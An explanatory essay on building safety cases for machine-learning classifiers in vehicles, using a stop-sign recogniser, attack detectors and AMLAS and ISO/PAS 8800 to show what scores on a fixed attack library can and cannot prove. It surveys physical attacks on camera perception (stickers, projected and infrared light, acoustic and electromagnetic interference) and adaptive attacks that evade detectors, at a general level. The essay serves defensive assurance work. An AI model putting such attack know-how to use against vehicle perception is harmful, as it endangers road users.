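# Assuring safety-critical classifiers against attacks outside the tested library

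## Classifiers, attacks and attack libraries

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a camera image or a record of network traffic, to one of a fixed set of classes. It is safety-critical when a wrong classification can injure people or disable something they depend on. Many of these programs are now machine-learning models. To recognise stop signs, for example, engineers fit a model to thousands of labelled pictures until it gets most of them right, rather than writing out rules. An attacker can often construct an input that makes such a model give a wrong answer, and the input may look ordinary to a human.

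Developers test a classifier against a fixed collection of known attacks before anyone approves the system. A good score then becomes evidence in the assurance case, the structured argument that the system is safe enough to use. But an attacker can use an attack outside the collection, and how well the score predicts the classifier's performance against it depends on the details of the test.

### A model that labels and a model that acts

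Hawkins (2025) describes a pipeline for road-sign recognition, a common perception example, in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. The paper was written for BSI, the British standards body, to show how developers might apply a standard on AI in road vehicles. Software evens out the light levels in frames from a video camera, removes sensor noise, and may reject a frame that is too dark or noisy to use. A model then draws a box around each object it finds, and a classifier labels the contents of each box, for example as "stop". The labels feed a database of nearby objects, which a decision component uses to choose the vehicle's actions. One wrong label won't necessarily cause a crash, because the vehicle gets many frames of each sign and may have other evidence, such as its GPS position, about where stop signs should be.

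A decision model, usually called a policy, chooses an action instead of assigning a label as a perception model does. One common way to train a policy is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in an environment and learns which ones bring the most reward. For example, a policy for road junctions might take in the vehicle's speed and a list of nearby objects, then choose to brake, wait or proceed. Formally, this policy is still a classifier, with actions as its classes. But each action changes the situation, so one bad choice alters every input that follows.

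Policies also have weaknesses of their own. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of twenty years of research, notes that false observations can distort an agent's decisions, as can tampering with the reward during training. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists attacks on planning separately from attacks on perception, and stresses that perception errors lead to unsafe plans. A policy that relies on a sign classifier is therefore vulnerable to the classifier's failures as well as its own.

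### Attacks and accidental faults

Mud on a stop sign is a fault, while a sticker designed to make the sign read as a speed limit is an attack. Both might cover a tenth of the sign, but mud can land anywhere, whereas the attacker searches for the spot where covering the sign most disrupts the classification. Engineers can estimate how often signs get muddy, but there is no comparable frequency for attacks, because attackers change their approach when they learn what works.

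Vassilev (2025), in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, makes the same distinction, separating inherent risk (errors and implementation flaws) from adversarial risk (deliberate action by a motivated adversary). Tekeste and colleagues also exclude natural shifts in the data from adversarial robustness. In safety work, Hawkins requires the sign model to maintain its performance over ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, all of which can occur without an attacker. Passing those tests is good evidence that the model can handle conditions such as fog, but weak evidence that it can withstand attacks such as stickers placed on a sign to fool it.

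To say anything precise about an attack, analysts first write down a threat model: what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows, and what the attacker can touch. The most widely shared vocabulary for this comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose taxonomy Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) published under the title *Adversarial Machine Learning*. For models that predict or classify, they list these goals:

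- availability breakdown, which stops the system from giving timely service
- integrity violation, which makes it give wrong outputs
- privacy compromise, which extracts information about the model or its training data.

They also list six capabilities, including control over the training data, control over the deployed model's inputs, and query access, which is the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs. Tekeste and colleagues add a budget for resources such as queries and computing power, and a limit on the kind of change the attacker may make. The stop sign case concerns evasion attacks, which alter the inputs of a trained model to get a wrong output.

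How an attacker finds a harmful input depends on what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the model and can compute its gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to each pixel pushes the model hardest towards a mistake. In projected gradient descent, a standard white-box method, the attacker takes a small step in that direction, trims the result back to the permitted amount of change, and repeats. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model, and either queries it and adjusts the input, or attacks a substitute model and hopes the result carries over. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent query methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the trained parameters.

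### Families, libraries and detectors

An attack family is a group of attacks that produce or deliver the misleading input in the same way. An attack library is the fixed collection of families, each with its settings, that testers run against a system. Real counterparts of such a library include the software toolkits CleverHans and Foolbox and the standardised benchmark RobustBench, all cited in *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026), a framework for testing perception models that use laser range data.

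Two further components often sit alongside the main classifier. An attack detector decides whether an input has been attacked at all. Its detection rate is the share of attacked inputs that it flags, its miss rate is the share that it doesn't, and its false alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags by mistake. A family classifier goes further and assigns the attacked input to a known family, which helps an operator choose a response. (In network screening the roles merge, since hostile traffic is the very thing the main classifier exists to find.)

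Attack families are groupings that people choose, not natural kinds. Five published attacks, each described by Vassilev and colleagues or Li and colleagues, illustrate this. Projected gradient descent and the Boundary Attack both edit pixels, but the Boundary Attack works only from the labels that the model returns. RP2 puts printed stickers on road signs, SLAP projects textures onto them, and ELA projects laser patterns onto them in real time.

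| Attack | Attacker's knowledge | What changes | Channel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Projected gradient descent | White-box | Pixel values | Image data |
| Boundary Attack | Black-box | Pixel values | Image data |
| RP2 | White-box | Look of the sign | Print |
| SLAP | White-box | Look of the sign | Light |
| ELA | Black-box | Look of the sign | Light |

Grouping the attacks by the attacker's knowledge gives two families and separates the two light attacks. Grouping by what the attack changes also gives two families, but with different members, and grouping by channel gives three. So a claim to have "tested three families" means little unless the tester states the grouping, and the same is true of a claim to have tested on a family left out of training. Leaving out "black-box attacks" still keeps projected light in the training data, through SLAP, while leaving out "light" removes it.

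Published taxonomies differ just as much. NIST's index has one entry for evasion and another for black-box evasion, so all five attacks in the table fall under two entries. Li and colleagues classify visual attacks by the attacker's knowledge, then by whether the attack is digital or physical, then by the type of model attacked. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, sort 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception into 20 attack methods, using sensor, stage of processing, medium and target module. *GhostImage* (2020) divides attacks by whether the goal is to create a sign that isn't there or alter one that is. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) places sound-based attacks under "imaging device manipulation", alongside attacks that exploit the camera's shutter and image processor.

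None of these groupings is wrong, but grouping by channel and method seems the most useful for judging a detector, because a detector works on the traces that interference leaves in the input, and the attacker's knowledge leaves no trace of its own. Whether the families in such a grouping leave different traces has to be tested empirically.

### The stop-sign example

For a worked example, Hawkins supplies the requirement that the model correctly detect stop signs on the vehicle's planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames where a stop sign exists within 80 metres. Hawkins derives this requirement from a tolerable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, using the frame rate, braking distance and number of detections the decision component needs. Companion requirements limit false detections and set a maximum position error of 1.2 metres.

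At 50 km/h a vehicle covers 80 metres in just under six seconds, or about 170 frames at an assumed 30 frames per second. The model can miss eight of those frames and still meet the 95% requirement on that sign. But the requirement is an average over frames, so a vehicle that passes twenty signs, with equal numbers of frames for each, could miss one sign in every frame and still score exactly 95%. Accidental errors might be spread across signs, but an attacker would try to concentrate them on one.

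Hawkins restricts the use case to shortcomings of the model itself and includes no attacker. The rest of the example is therefore invented: a manufacturer adds an attack detector to the sign classifier and tests it on a library of five families, with 300 test attacks each, 1,500 in total. **The library and all its test figures are illustrative and describe no real product.** One test attack is one approach to a stop sign from 80 metres with the interference present, however many frames that takes. The families do have real precedents:

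- Pixel changes. The attacker edits the image data between camera and model, using the model's gradients. This needs a way into the data stream, which is a lot to assume of someone standing at a roadside, although Li and colleagues list a 2024 attack that intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it.
- Stickers. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) credits Eykholt and colleagues, who made RP2, as the first to investigate the robustness of sign classifiers, with printed black-and-white stickers that misled the recognition system.
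- Projected light. The beam can fall on the sign or enter the lens. In *GhostImage* a projector aimed at a camera made an object detector report a stop sign, by way of lens flare and exposure control.
- Acoustic disturbance. Sound shakes parts of the camera and smears the image.
- Electromagnetic injection. Zhang and Yang (2024), in *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection*, examined interference that reaches the camera's electronics and leaves images noisy or incomplete, so that object detectors give wrong results. Dedicated defences have followed, including the detector in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026).

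*Giving AI a Headache* (Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues, 2026) tested an acoustic attack by fixing a webcam to a loudspeaker, pointing it at a monitor showing 100 test photographs, and playing steady tones of up to 200 Hz. Tones in two bands, 20–30 Hz and roughly 155–180 Hz, reduced the share of detections with confidence of at least 0.5 by nearly 10%. The detector missed objects, mislabelled them, or reported objects that weren't there. The drop is modest, and because the camera was fixed to the speaker, the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but not an attack from across a street. Earlier ultrasound attacks on image stabilisers reached success rates near 100%, but only at short range.

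### Three kinds of novelty

Every attack on a deployed system is new in some sense, since the exact input has never occurred before, but how it is new matters a great deal.

The mildest case is a new example from a known family, such as a sticker made by the same method as the 300 in the library but placed on a different sign in different weather. Library testing addresses this case directly, provided the settings match. If all the acoustic tests used 160 Hz, a 25 Hz tone is in the same family but hasn't been tested.

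The next case is a known attack family redesigned to defeat the defence. The attacker learns that a detector is in place and designs stickers that fool the sign classifier and evade the detector. Researchers call this an adaptive attack, and defences have a poor record against it. Vassilev and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs, and that Tramèr and colleagues later defeated 13 published defences by designing an attack for each. Including stickers in the library gives no assurance about adaptive stickers unless the testers built some.

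An unseen family is one that the library doesn't contain, whether or not anyone has invented it yet. Ji and colleagues introduced acoustic attacks on camera stabilisation in 2021, so even a careful team assembling a library in 2020 would have had no reason to include them. Unseen families can also be simple. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had used no optimisation and had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images. A library of gradient methods could easily lack all three techniques.

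Good results on one kind of novel attack don't imply good results on another. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, recommends reporting robustness around known attacks and detection of left-out attack families separately, because neither can substitute for the other.

Some attacks fall between the categories. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) reports coloured strips that appear when the attacker tunes the interference carefully. The channel is in the library but the visible trace is new, so a detector that relies on the trace may do no better on this attack than on an unseen family. Khan and colleagues simulated an attack that combines an infrared laser with false laser-range signals. A library might contain both parts but not the combination, which is more cautiously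 treated as unseen.

Even an attack that uses only infrared light is hard to place inside or outside a library. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) attacked sign classifiers with changing near-infrared patterns that people can't see, and report high success rates on two signs and 12 models at distances of up to 20 metres. Their attack is unseen if the library's family is "visible patterns from a projector", but if the family is "light", a tester can list it as covered without running any infrared tests.

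## How a library score is used in an assurance case

A detection rate is only one piece of evidence in an assurance case, which engineers usually call a "safety case" when it covers only safety. To judge how much the rate contributes, a reviewer has to find where the argument uses it and what else the argument needs.

### The parts of the argument

A claim is a statement that the manufacturer wants a reviewer to accept, such as "the detector flags at least 90% of attacked approaches to a stop sign". Context specifies the camera, software version, roads and attacks that the claim covers. Evidence is a record, such as a test report. An inference leads from evidence to a claim, or from several small claims to a larger one. An assumption is something the argument relies on but does not support, for example that nobody can reach the cable between the camera and the computer.

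Many engineers draw the case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims branching below it and evidence at the bottom. The diagram makes clear which evidence belongs to which claim, but a bad inference is harder to spot because it may appear only as a line between two boxes. Engineers can mark such a line with an assurance claim point, a small square showing that the link needs its own supporting argument.

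### Where attack tests enter AMLAS

AMLAS is a University of York method for building the safety case of a machine-learning component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), divides the work into six stages (scoping, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment) and gives a template argument for each. Hawkins also wrote the stop-sign use case. Developers have since applied AMLAS in healthcare, automotive and aerospace projects, according to *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*, by Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025).

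The verification stage starts from a trained model, a list of safety requirements and a set of verification data. A team sufficiently independent of the developers carries out at least one test or mathematical proof for each requirement. The team logs what it did and why, and how it kept the verification data from the developers. Hawkins and colleagues insist on this secrecy because developers who see the samples can make the model pass on them without making it robust to the wider class of failures.

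An attack library only partly meets that condition. The test team can hide its 300 sticker attacks, but the developers know that the library contains stickers and have probably trained the detector on stickers of their own. Secrecy prevents them from fitting the detector to the particular samples in the library, but they can still fit it to the five families.

When the team relies on tests, the template splits "the model satisfies the requirement" into smaller claims:

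- the test results meet the requirement
- the test data are sufficient to verify the intent of the requirement in the operating environment
- the test platform is representative enough of the platform that the vehicle will use.

The detection rate belongs under the claim about results. The choice of library belongs under the claim about sufficient data, where the evidence is a written justification in the team's own log. AMLAS doesn't develop the claim about the platform. A manufacturer can therefore support the results with 1,500 tests and everything else with a paragraph of prose, and all the claims will look equally well supported in the finished diagram.

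AMLAS includes a systematic way to find gaps in test data, but it doesn't help with unseen attack families. Hawkins and colleagues combine 43 types of road sign with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion, which gives 16,856 combinations. A team can check these and find that its data has, for example, no half-covered 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. The search finds only missing combinations of things the team has already listed. In an attack library, it would show that stickers had not been tested at night, but it would miss an unseen family because that family would not be on the list.

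The verification stage in the 2021 AMLAS text does not itself require developers to test attacks. The text's definition of robustness covers inputs that differ from the training data but resemble it, with flooded roads and sensor failure as examples. Under a note on security, a security requirement should count as a safety requirement only if it influences the safety criticality of the model's output. A requirement to withstand attacks that hide stop signs clearly meets that condition, but developers have to write it themselves.

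Hawkins and colleagues mention attackers only in the deployment stage, where they list adversarial behaviour as a cause of erroneous inputs, along with noise and environmental complexity. Developers must record these inputs in a log, then argue that the system monitors for them and responds acceptably. An attack detector is one such monitor, and its detection rate can serve as evidence that the monitoring is good enough. But this argument covers only the erroneous behaviour that the developers identified, and they must justify that they identified enough of it. If they didn't think of an attack family when they built the library, they probably didn't log it either.

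### ISO/PAS 8800

For road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has also published a specification, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800. According to its introduction, it can't give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low residual risk, because applications vary so much and the technology moves so fast. Instead it sets out principles for an argument that each project builds for itself. One clause covers the context of these arguments, the categories of evidence, the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and how to evaluate the result. A later clause covers periodic re-evaluation while the vehicles are in use. The August 2024 draft also gave examples of assurance claim points attached to an assumption, an inference and an item of evidence.

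Hawkins builds the argument for the stop-sign model in five fragments:

1. A vehicle-level safety analysis produces requirements, such as correct detection in 95% of frames.
2. The developers turn these into a requirement on the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 (one score that combines missed, false and misplaced detections), and state the range of conditions over which it must hold.
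3. They set requirements for the data and check about 52,000 images from German roads against them.
4. They train many candidate models, choose the one with the best trade-off between missed and false signs, and record the reason.
5. A separate team verifies the chosen model, with extra images for extreme conditions. In Hawkins's example the model keeps its 0.90 until simulated haze reaches a level of 0.5.

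Attack results would go in the last fragment. But verification checks a model against requirements from the first two, and none of Hawkins's requirements there cover attacks, so a 95% detection rate would not support any claim. The hypothetical manufacturer therefore has to add a requirement, for instance that the detector flags at least 90% of the attacks in the library.

It is harder to tell whether ISO/PAS 8800 itself calls for such a requirement. Hawkins summarises the specification's requirements phase by phase and mentions no attackers, but also notes that the example leaves some requirements out. A trade publication, Automotive IQ's *Understanding ISO/PAS 8800 in Vehicle Safety Systems*, lists cybersecurity and protection from malicious attacks among the areas covered. ISO gives the scope as risk from output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI elements,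 and one could argue that an attack exposes an output insufficiency. This evidence doesn't settle the question, so a manufacturer that cites the specification to support its attack tests should name the clause. The answer may also change, because in February 2026 ISO moved the document to stage 90.92, its code for a publication due for revision.

ISO/SAE 21434, the security standard for road vehicles, is the obvious place to look for attack requirements. *Update on ISO SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025), from the engineering company HORIBA MIRA, describes the standard's requirements for verification and validation as "very high-level". A technical report, ISO/SAE TR 8477, is intended to add guidance, but only as informative content, which manufacturers don't have to follow. The contents of an attack library therefore seem likely to remain largely the manufacturer's choice.

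### The usual argument, premise by premise

Suppose that the detector flags 1,425 of the 1,500 attacks in the library, or 95%, against the requirement of 90%. (Like the library, these figures are invented.) The manufacturer then argues as follows:

1. The library represents the relevant attacks.
2. The test samples represent each family.
3. The measured rates are high enough.
4. The rates will hold in service.
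5. The response to a detected attack is safe.
6. Therefore, the risk from attacks is acceptable.

The conclusion follows from the five premises if "high enough" means "high enough to make the remaining risk acceptable, given how often people attack stop signs and how much harm a missed attack does". The premises include neither figure. If "high enough" only means "above 90%", the argument is incomplete until somebody derives the 90% from a risk target. Hawkins could do this for accidental errors, but attacks have no stable frequency to start from, so a 90% threshold may be largely arbitrary.

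The premises themselves are easier to test. We can suppose that a premise is false and check whether the score could still be 95%.

The library score provides no evidence that the library represents the relevant attacks. If the detector flagged 1,425 library attacks, the test report would be the same whether it caught or missed every infrared attack, because those attacks are outside the library. A score of 99% would be no better evidence for this premise than 95%, because all the extra successes come from the same five families.

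The score also does not support the premise that the samples represent each family. If the testers put all 300 stickers on clean signs in daylight, the detector might score very well and still fail at dusk. A very high score could even be a reason to check whether the samples were too easy.

The score supports only the premise about measured rates, and it supports that premise well, apart from sampling error. If the detector flagged only 80% of attacks like those in the library, it would be extremely unlikely to flag 95% in 1,500 independent tests.

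Whether the rates hold in service depends on the attacker and the hardware, which a bench test usually keeps fixed. The attacker can switch to adaptive attacks, and the hardware can differ from what was tested. Hawkins accepts training images from a different camera because it performs comparably and has the same resolution. That seems reasonable for rain and sunlight. But acoustic and electromagnetic attacks work through the camera's moving parts and electronics, and two cameras with the same resolution can differ a lot in both.

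A test that only counts alarms doesn't assess how the car responds to them. In one AMLAS example, a car hands control back to the driver when the light gets too low. If a car did the same on an attack alarm 80 metres from a junction at 50 km/h, the driver would have under six seconds before the car reached the junction. Braking on every alarm is also risky. Hawkins notes that needless stops increase the potential for rear-end collisions. An attacker who can set off the detector at will could also use it to stop cars.

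Taking a majority vote over several frames, a common way to tolerate errors, also works less well against attacks. Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector with a required accuracy of 80%, in a system that uses the majority result from a series of frames. With five frames and independent errors, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. But an attacker's sticker appears in all five frames, so the errors aren't independent and the majority may be wrong.

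The table matches each premise to the nearest claim in AMLAS and to evidence that could support it.

| Premise | Nearest claim in AMLAS | Evidence that could support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The library represents the relevant attacks | The test data are sufficient; the developers identified enough erroneous behaviour | A threat model, reasons for each omission, results on families left out of training |
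| The samples represent each family | The test data are sufficient | A record of settings, distances, light and weather for each family |
| The measured rates are high enough | The test results meet the requirement | The detection rate, plus a derivation of the threshold |
| The rates hold in service | The test platform is representative; the component still meets its requirements in operation | Tests on the production camera, adaptive attacks, field monitoring |
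| The response is safe | The system responds acceptably to erroneous inputs | Whole-vehicle tests with real and false alarms |

### Three ways to record the gap

A manufacturer who can't show that the library represents the relevant attacks has to account for that in the assurance case. One way is to state an assumption that attackers will use only the five families in the library. This keeps the argument intact and makes its weak point visible. But AMLAS requires developers to monitor key assumptions throughout operation and have measures ready in case one fails, and this assumption is hard to monitor because an unseen family that gets past the detector raises no alarm. The manufacturer would need an independent sign of trouble, such as vehicles repeatedly failing to detect a stop sign where the map shows one.

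A second option is to narrow the claim. The manufacturer claims only that the detector flags at least 90% of attacks from five named families, at the tested settings and on the tested camera, rather than that "the risk from attacks is acceptable". The evidence supports this narrower claim much better. The claim also fits ISO/PAS 8800, which, in Hawkins's summary, requires developers to tell the team responsible for the whole vehicle when the system meets its safety requirements in only part of the input space. That team then has to deal with the risk from all other attacks, and the danger is that nobody does. "95% of the attacks in our library" can easily be shortened to "95% of attacks" in a summary for managers.

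The manufacturer can also record the gap as a defeater, which is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. People often phrase a defeater as an "unless" clause attached to the claim. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) presents a one-page form for documenting defeaters, based on 16 criteria drawn from a review of 46 papers. The form covers what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the project deals with it, including any remaining risk. Each completed form also lists the defeater's status, such as open, mitigated or residual.

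Gohar and colleagues complain that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work". "Unless the attack is outside the library" isn't much better, because a useful card has to name a mechanism. The card below, for the stop-sign example, uses the near-infrared attack published by Kühr and colleagues. Everything else on it is invented.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Affected claim | The library represents the relevant attacks |
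| Defeater | Unless someone lights the sign with changing near-infrared patterns |
| Source | Published attack with high success rates at up to 20 metres |
| Rationale | All 300 projected-light tests used visible light |
| Underlying assumption | The production camera records near-infrared light |
| Severity | High if the vehicle misses the sign; likelihood unknown |
| Contributors | A perception engineer and a security tester |
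| Trigger | An infrared source within range of a sign |
| Scope | Camera, sign classifier and attack detector |
| Mitigation | Fit an infrared filter; add infrared attacks to the library and retest |
| Limitations | The filter may weaken the camera at night |
| Residual risk | Other families outside the library |
| Status | Open |

The underlying assumption is probably the most valuable line on this card, because an engineer can check it in an afternoon. If the production camera already filters out infrared, the defeater mostly goes away. If not, the team can retest and then close the card. But closing it does not reduce the last kind of risk on the card, which comes from attack families that nobody on the project has thought of. The manufacturer needs a separate card for that risk, and no amount of library testing can move that card to "mitigated". It should be marked "residual", with monitoring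 and a date for the next review.

A completed form can still contain a poor answer, as the drone example from Gohar and colleagues shows. Their card records a challenge to the claim that a drone's detect-and-avoid system reliably identifies nearby hazards. Partial occlusion or radar clutter can make the sensors disagree, so that the system switches between "avoid" and "ignore". The recorded mitigation is to keep the camera from pointing too close to the sun. That should help with glare, which the card also lists as a trigger, but it has no obvious effect on radar clutter. The card is rightly still marked "open" and lists a remaining risk of missed aircraft. A reviewer can notice the mismatch because everything is on one page, which may be the best argument for the format. So far the evidence for the format consists of two case studies by its inventors, who leave user studies to future work.

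### A number or a judgement

Once the premises and defeaters are written down, someone has to decide how much confidence the argument deserves, and people disagree about whether to express that confidence as a number. Gohar and colleagues cite several attempts to quantify confidence in assurance cases, but also cite earlier work warning that people can manipulate such figures to create an illusion of rigour. Their own approach draws on Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's framework for building and challenging assurance cases, in which reviewers weigh a claim against opposing arguments. Gohar and colleagues write that a challenge in Assurance 2.0 needs an explicit rationale and stated premises before anyone can evaluate or rebut it, and Rushby holds that a challenge without a defined scope isn't falsifiable.

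Numbers do have one use, which is to show how doubts about separate premises combine. In the stop-sign argument, suppose a reviewer is 90% confident that the library represents the relevant attacks, 90% that the samples represent their families, 95% that the measured rates are high enough, 80% that they will hold in service and 90% that the response is safe. (These are degrees of belief in the premises, separate from the 95% detection rate.) If the doubts are independent, the reviewer should be about 55% confident that all five premises are true. Without independence, the figure could be anywhere from 45% to 80%. Either way, it is well below what most people would guess from five premises that each look fairly safe.

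If the manufacturer runs thousands more library tests and the reviewer's confidence in the measured rates rises from 95% to 99%, the total rises by about two points. If a colleague instead persuades the reviewer that the library has only a 50% chance of representing the relevant attacks, the total falls by about 25 points, to 31%. Further work on whether the library represents those attacks would therefore matter more than further library tests.

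It also shows what is wrong with using the total as a pass mark. The total depends far more on the figure for the library, which is somebody's opinion of what attackers will do, than on the figure for the measured rates, which comes from data. A manufacturer who needs a higher total can get it by being a little more optimistic about the library. Written judgements can be manipulated too. Gohar and colleagues expect some "defeater hacking", in which a team documents many minor doubts and omits the serious ones.

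ISO/PAS 8800 gives both quantitative targets and qualitative arguments a role, which seems right for attack testing if each is used for the right purpose. The detection rate should be a number with its uncertainty. Confidence in the library should be a reasoned judgement, with its defeaters listed, that another expert can challenge. A reviewer can put a figure on that judgement to see how much depends on it, but that figure shouldn't appear in the summary beside the measured rate as if it had been measured too.

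## What a score on a fixed library measures

To get a detection rate, testers generate attacks, separate the data used to build the detector from the data used to judge it, choose how suspicious an input must look to trigger an alarm, and count the attacks that get through. Their choices can change the rate a great deal, so a reviewer who sees only "95%" should ask how the testers arrived at it.

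### From attacks to a miss count

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), Metzen, Genewein and colleagues ran an early and fairly simple version of the test. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They made one attacked copy of every training image and trained a small neural network, attached to the classifier's inner layers, to tell the copies from the originals. Then they made an attacked copy of every test image and scored the detector on the originals and copies together. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the detector was right more than 80% of the time for every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy below 30%, even though people could see no difference between the copies and the originals.

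Metzen and colleagues trained a separate detector for each attack. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same design for its standard results, with one detector for each of five attack families. This is a good test of whether an attack leaves a trace that a detector can learn. But a car has one detector, and the attack family isn't known in advance, so good scores from five specialised detectors are weak evidence of how well one detector would handle all five families. Metzen and colleagues left that problem to future work and called it essential for safety-related applications.

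The next step is to split the data. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, leave the classifier alone and train a second model, the verifier, to judge whether the classifier's label is believable. They divide the training images into four parts that don't overlap:

- 20% for finding patterns inside the classifier that distinguish genuine images from attacked ones
- 50% for training the verifier
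- 15% for choosing the best version of it
- 15% for setting the alarm threshold.

They keep the official test images for the final evaluation, much as a test team following AMLAS hides its verification data from the developers.

A random split is not enough for video, because two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are almost the same picture. If one goes into training and the other into the test, a detector can score well by recognising the junction. The manufacturer in the stop-sign example should split the data by location, and keep all the frames from one approach, with every attacked version of them, on the same side of the split.

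Testers also have to decide which attacks to count. Vashagh and Razavi-Far start with images that the classifier labels correctly and keep only the attacks that change the label to the one the attacker wanted, 1,000 of them for each test. Metzen and colleagues also counted failed attacks in their main tests. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 150 of 300 stickers fool the sign classifier, and that a detector misses 15 stickers, all among those 150. The detection rate is 95% for all the stickers but 90% for those that fool the classifier, so testers have to say which attacks they counted.

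### Setting the threshold

Most detectors give each input a suspicion score and raise an alarm if the score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. Testers normally choose an acceptable false alarm rate first, then set the threshold using only clean inputs. Vashagh and Razavi-Far set each class's threshold at the score that 95% of its clean calibration images stay below. On new clean images, their verifier's false alarm rate was between 5.1% and 5.6%, close to the intended 5%.

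This step uses no attacks, so a gap in the library can't affect the false alarm rate. The rate can change only if the clean inputs change, for example because of a new camera or the first snow of the year.

Researchers often use false alarm rates of 1% to 5%. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), for instance, sets a target of 2%. These rates are fine for comparing detectors but far too high for a car. At 30 frames a second, a camera produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a 1% rate means about 1,080 false alarms an hour, and 5% means 5,400. To average one false alarm an hour, the detector must flag fewer than 0.001% of clean frames.

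If frames were independent and each had a 1% chance of a false alarm, requiring an alarm in three consecutive frames would reduce false alarms to about one every nine hours. But if low sun triggers the detector in one frame, it will probably trigger it in the next thirty as well. The manufacturer therefore can't calculate the hourly false alarm rate from single frames and needs to measure it on long recordings of ordinary driving.

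A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers the detection rate. On CIFAR-10, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier flagged 39% of the attacks from one standard method at a 5% false alarm rate, but only 22% at 1%. It would presumably flag fewer still at a false alarm rate that drivers would tolerate. A detection rate is almost meaningless without its false alarm rate, since a detector that flags everything detects 100% of attacks.

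Some common summary figures hide this problem, including the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random attacked image gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the verifier flagged only 2.4% of one type of attack at a 5% false alarm rate, even though its AUC for that attack was 72%. It therefore flagged attacked images less often than clean ones. The AUC was still well above 50% because it also covers thresholds that nobody would use. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, recommend that researchers report at least the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate.

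Precision, the share of alarms that are real, can also mislead because it depends on how many inputs are attacked. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* reports precision on a test set in which half the images are attacked. On such a set, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 2% false alarm rate would have a precision of 98%. If only one input in 10,000 were attacked, about one of the same detector's alarms in 200 would be real.

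### How much 300 tests can show

Even a perfect result leaves some doubt about the true miss rate. If that rate is *p* for stickers, the chance of no misses in 300 independent tests is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% when *p* is 1%. A higher miss rate would make a perfect result even less likely, so testers who see no misses can state with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 1%. When there are no misses, dividing three by the number of tests gives approximately this upper limit.

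If the classifier misses some attacks, testers calculate the miss rate at which they would see that many misses or fewer only 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound.

| Misses in 300 tests | Observed miss rate | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.6% |
| 60 | 20% | 24% |

These are one-sided bounds. With no misses, the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is 1.2%, so a report should state which kind it uses. Each bound also applies to only one family. To be 95% confident about all five families at once, the manufacturer could use 99% confidence for each, which raises the bound for a family with no misses to 1.5%.

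To lower the bound for one family from 1% to 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 attacks without a miss. They need the same number again for each of the other families.

All this assumes that the tests are independent, which is often false. Suppose the 300 sticker attacks come from 30 recordings of a road, with ten stickers added to each by computer. If the detector catches one sticker in a recording with good light and a plain background, it will probably catch the other nine. A standard approximation for the effective number of tests is

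*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of attacks, *m* is the number from each recording, and *ρ* measures how similar the results within a recording are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If *ρ* is 0.5, the 300 attacks are worth about 55 independent ones, and a perfect result bounds the miss rate at 5.3% instead of 1%. If *ρ* is 1, they are worth 30, and the bound is 9.5%.

A test with no misses gives the manufacturer no way to estimate *ρ*, because all the results are the same. The cautious course is to count recordings instead of attacks, and to treat a recording as a miss if any of its ten attacks succeeds. Likewise, if ten sticker designs each appear in 30 tests, the cautious course is to count the designs instead of the tests. Counting frames would be far worse than counting attacks. Each approach lasts about 170 frames, so 300 approaches contain about 51,000, and an analyst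 who treated those frames as independent could claim a bound of 0.006%.

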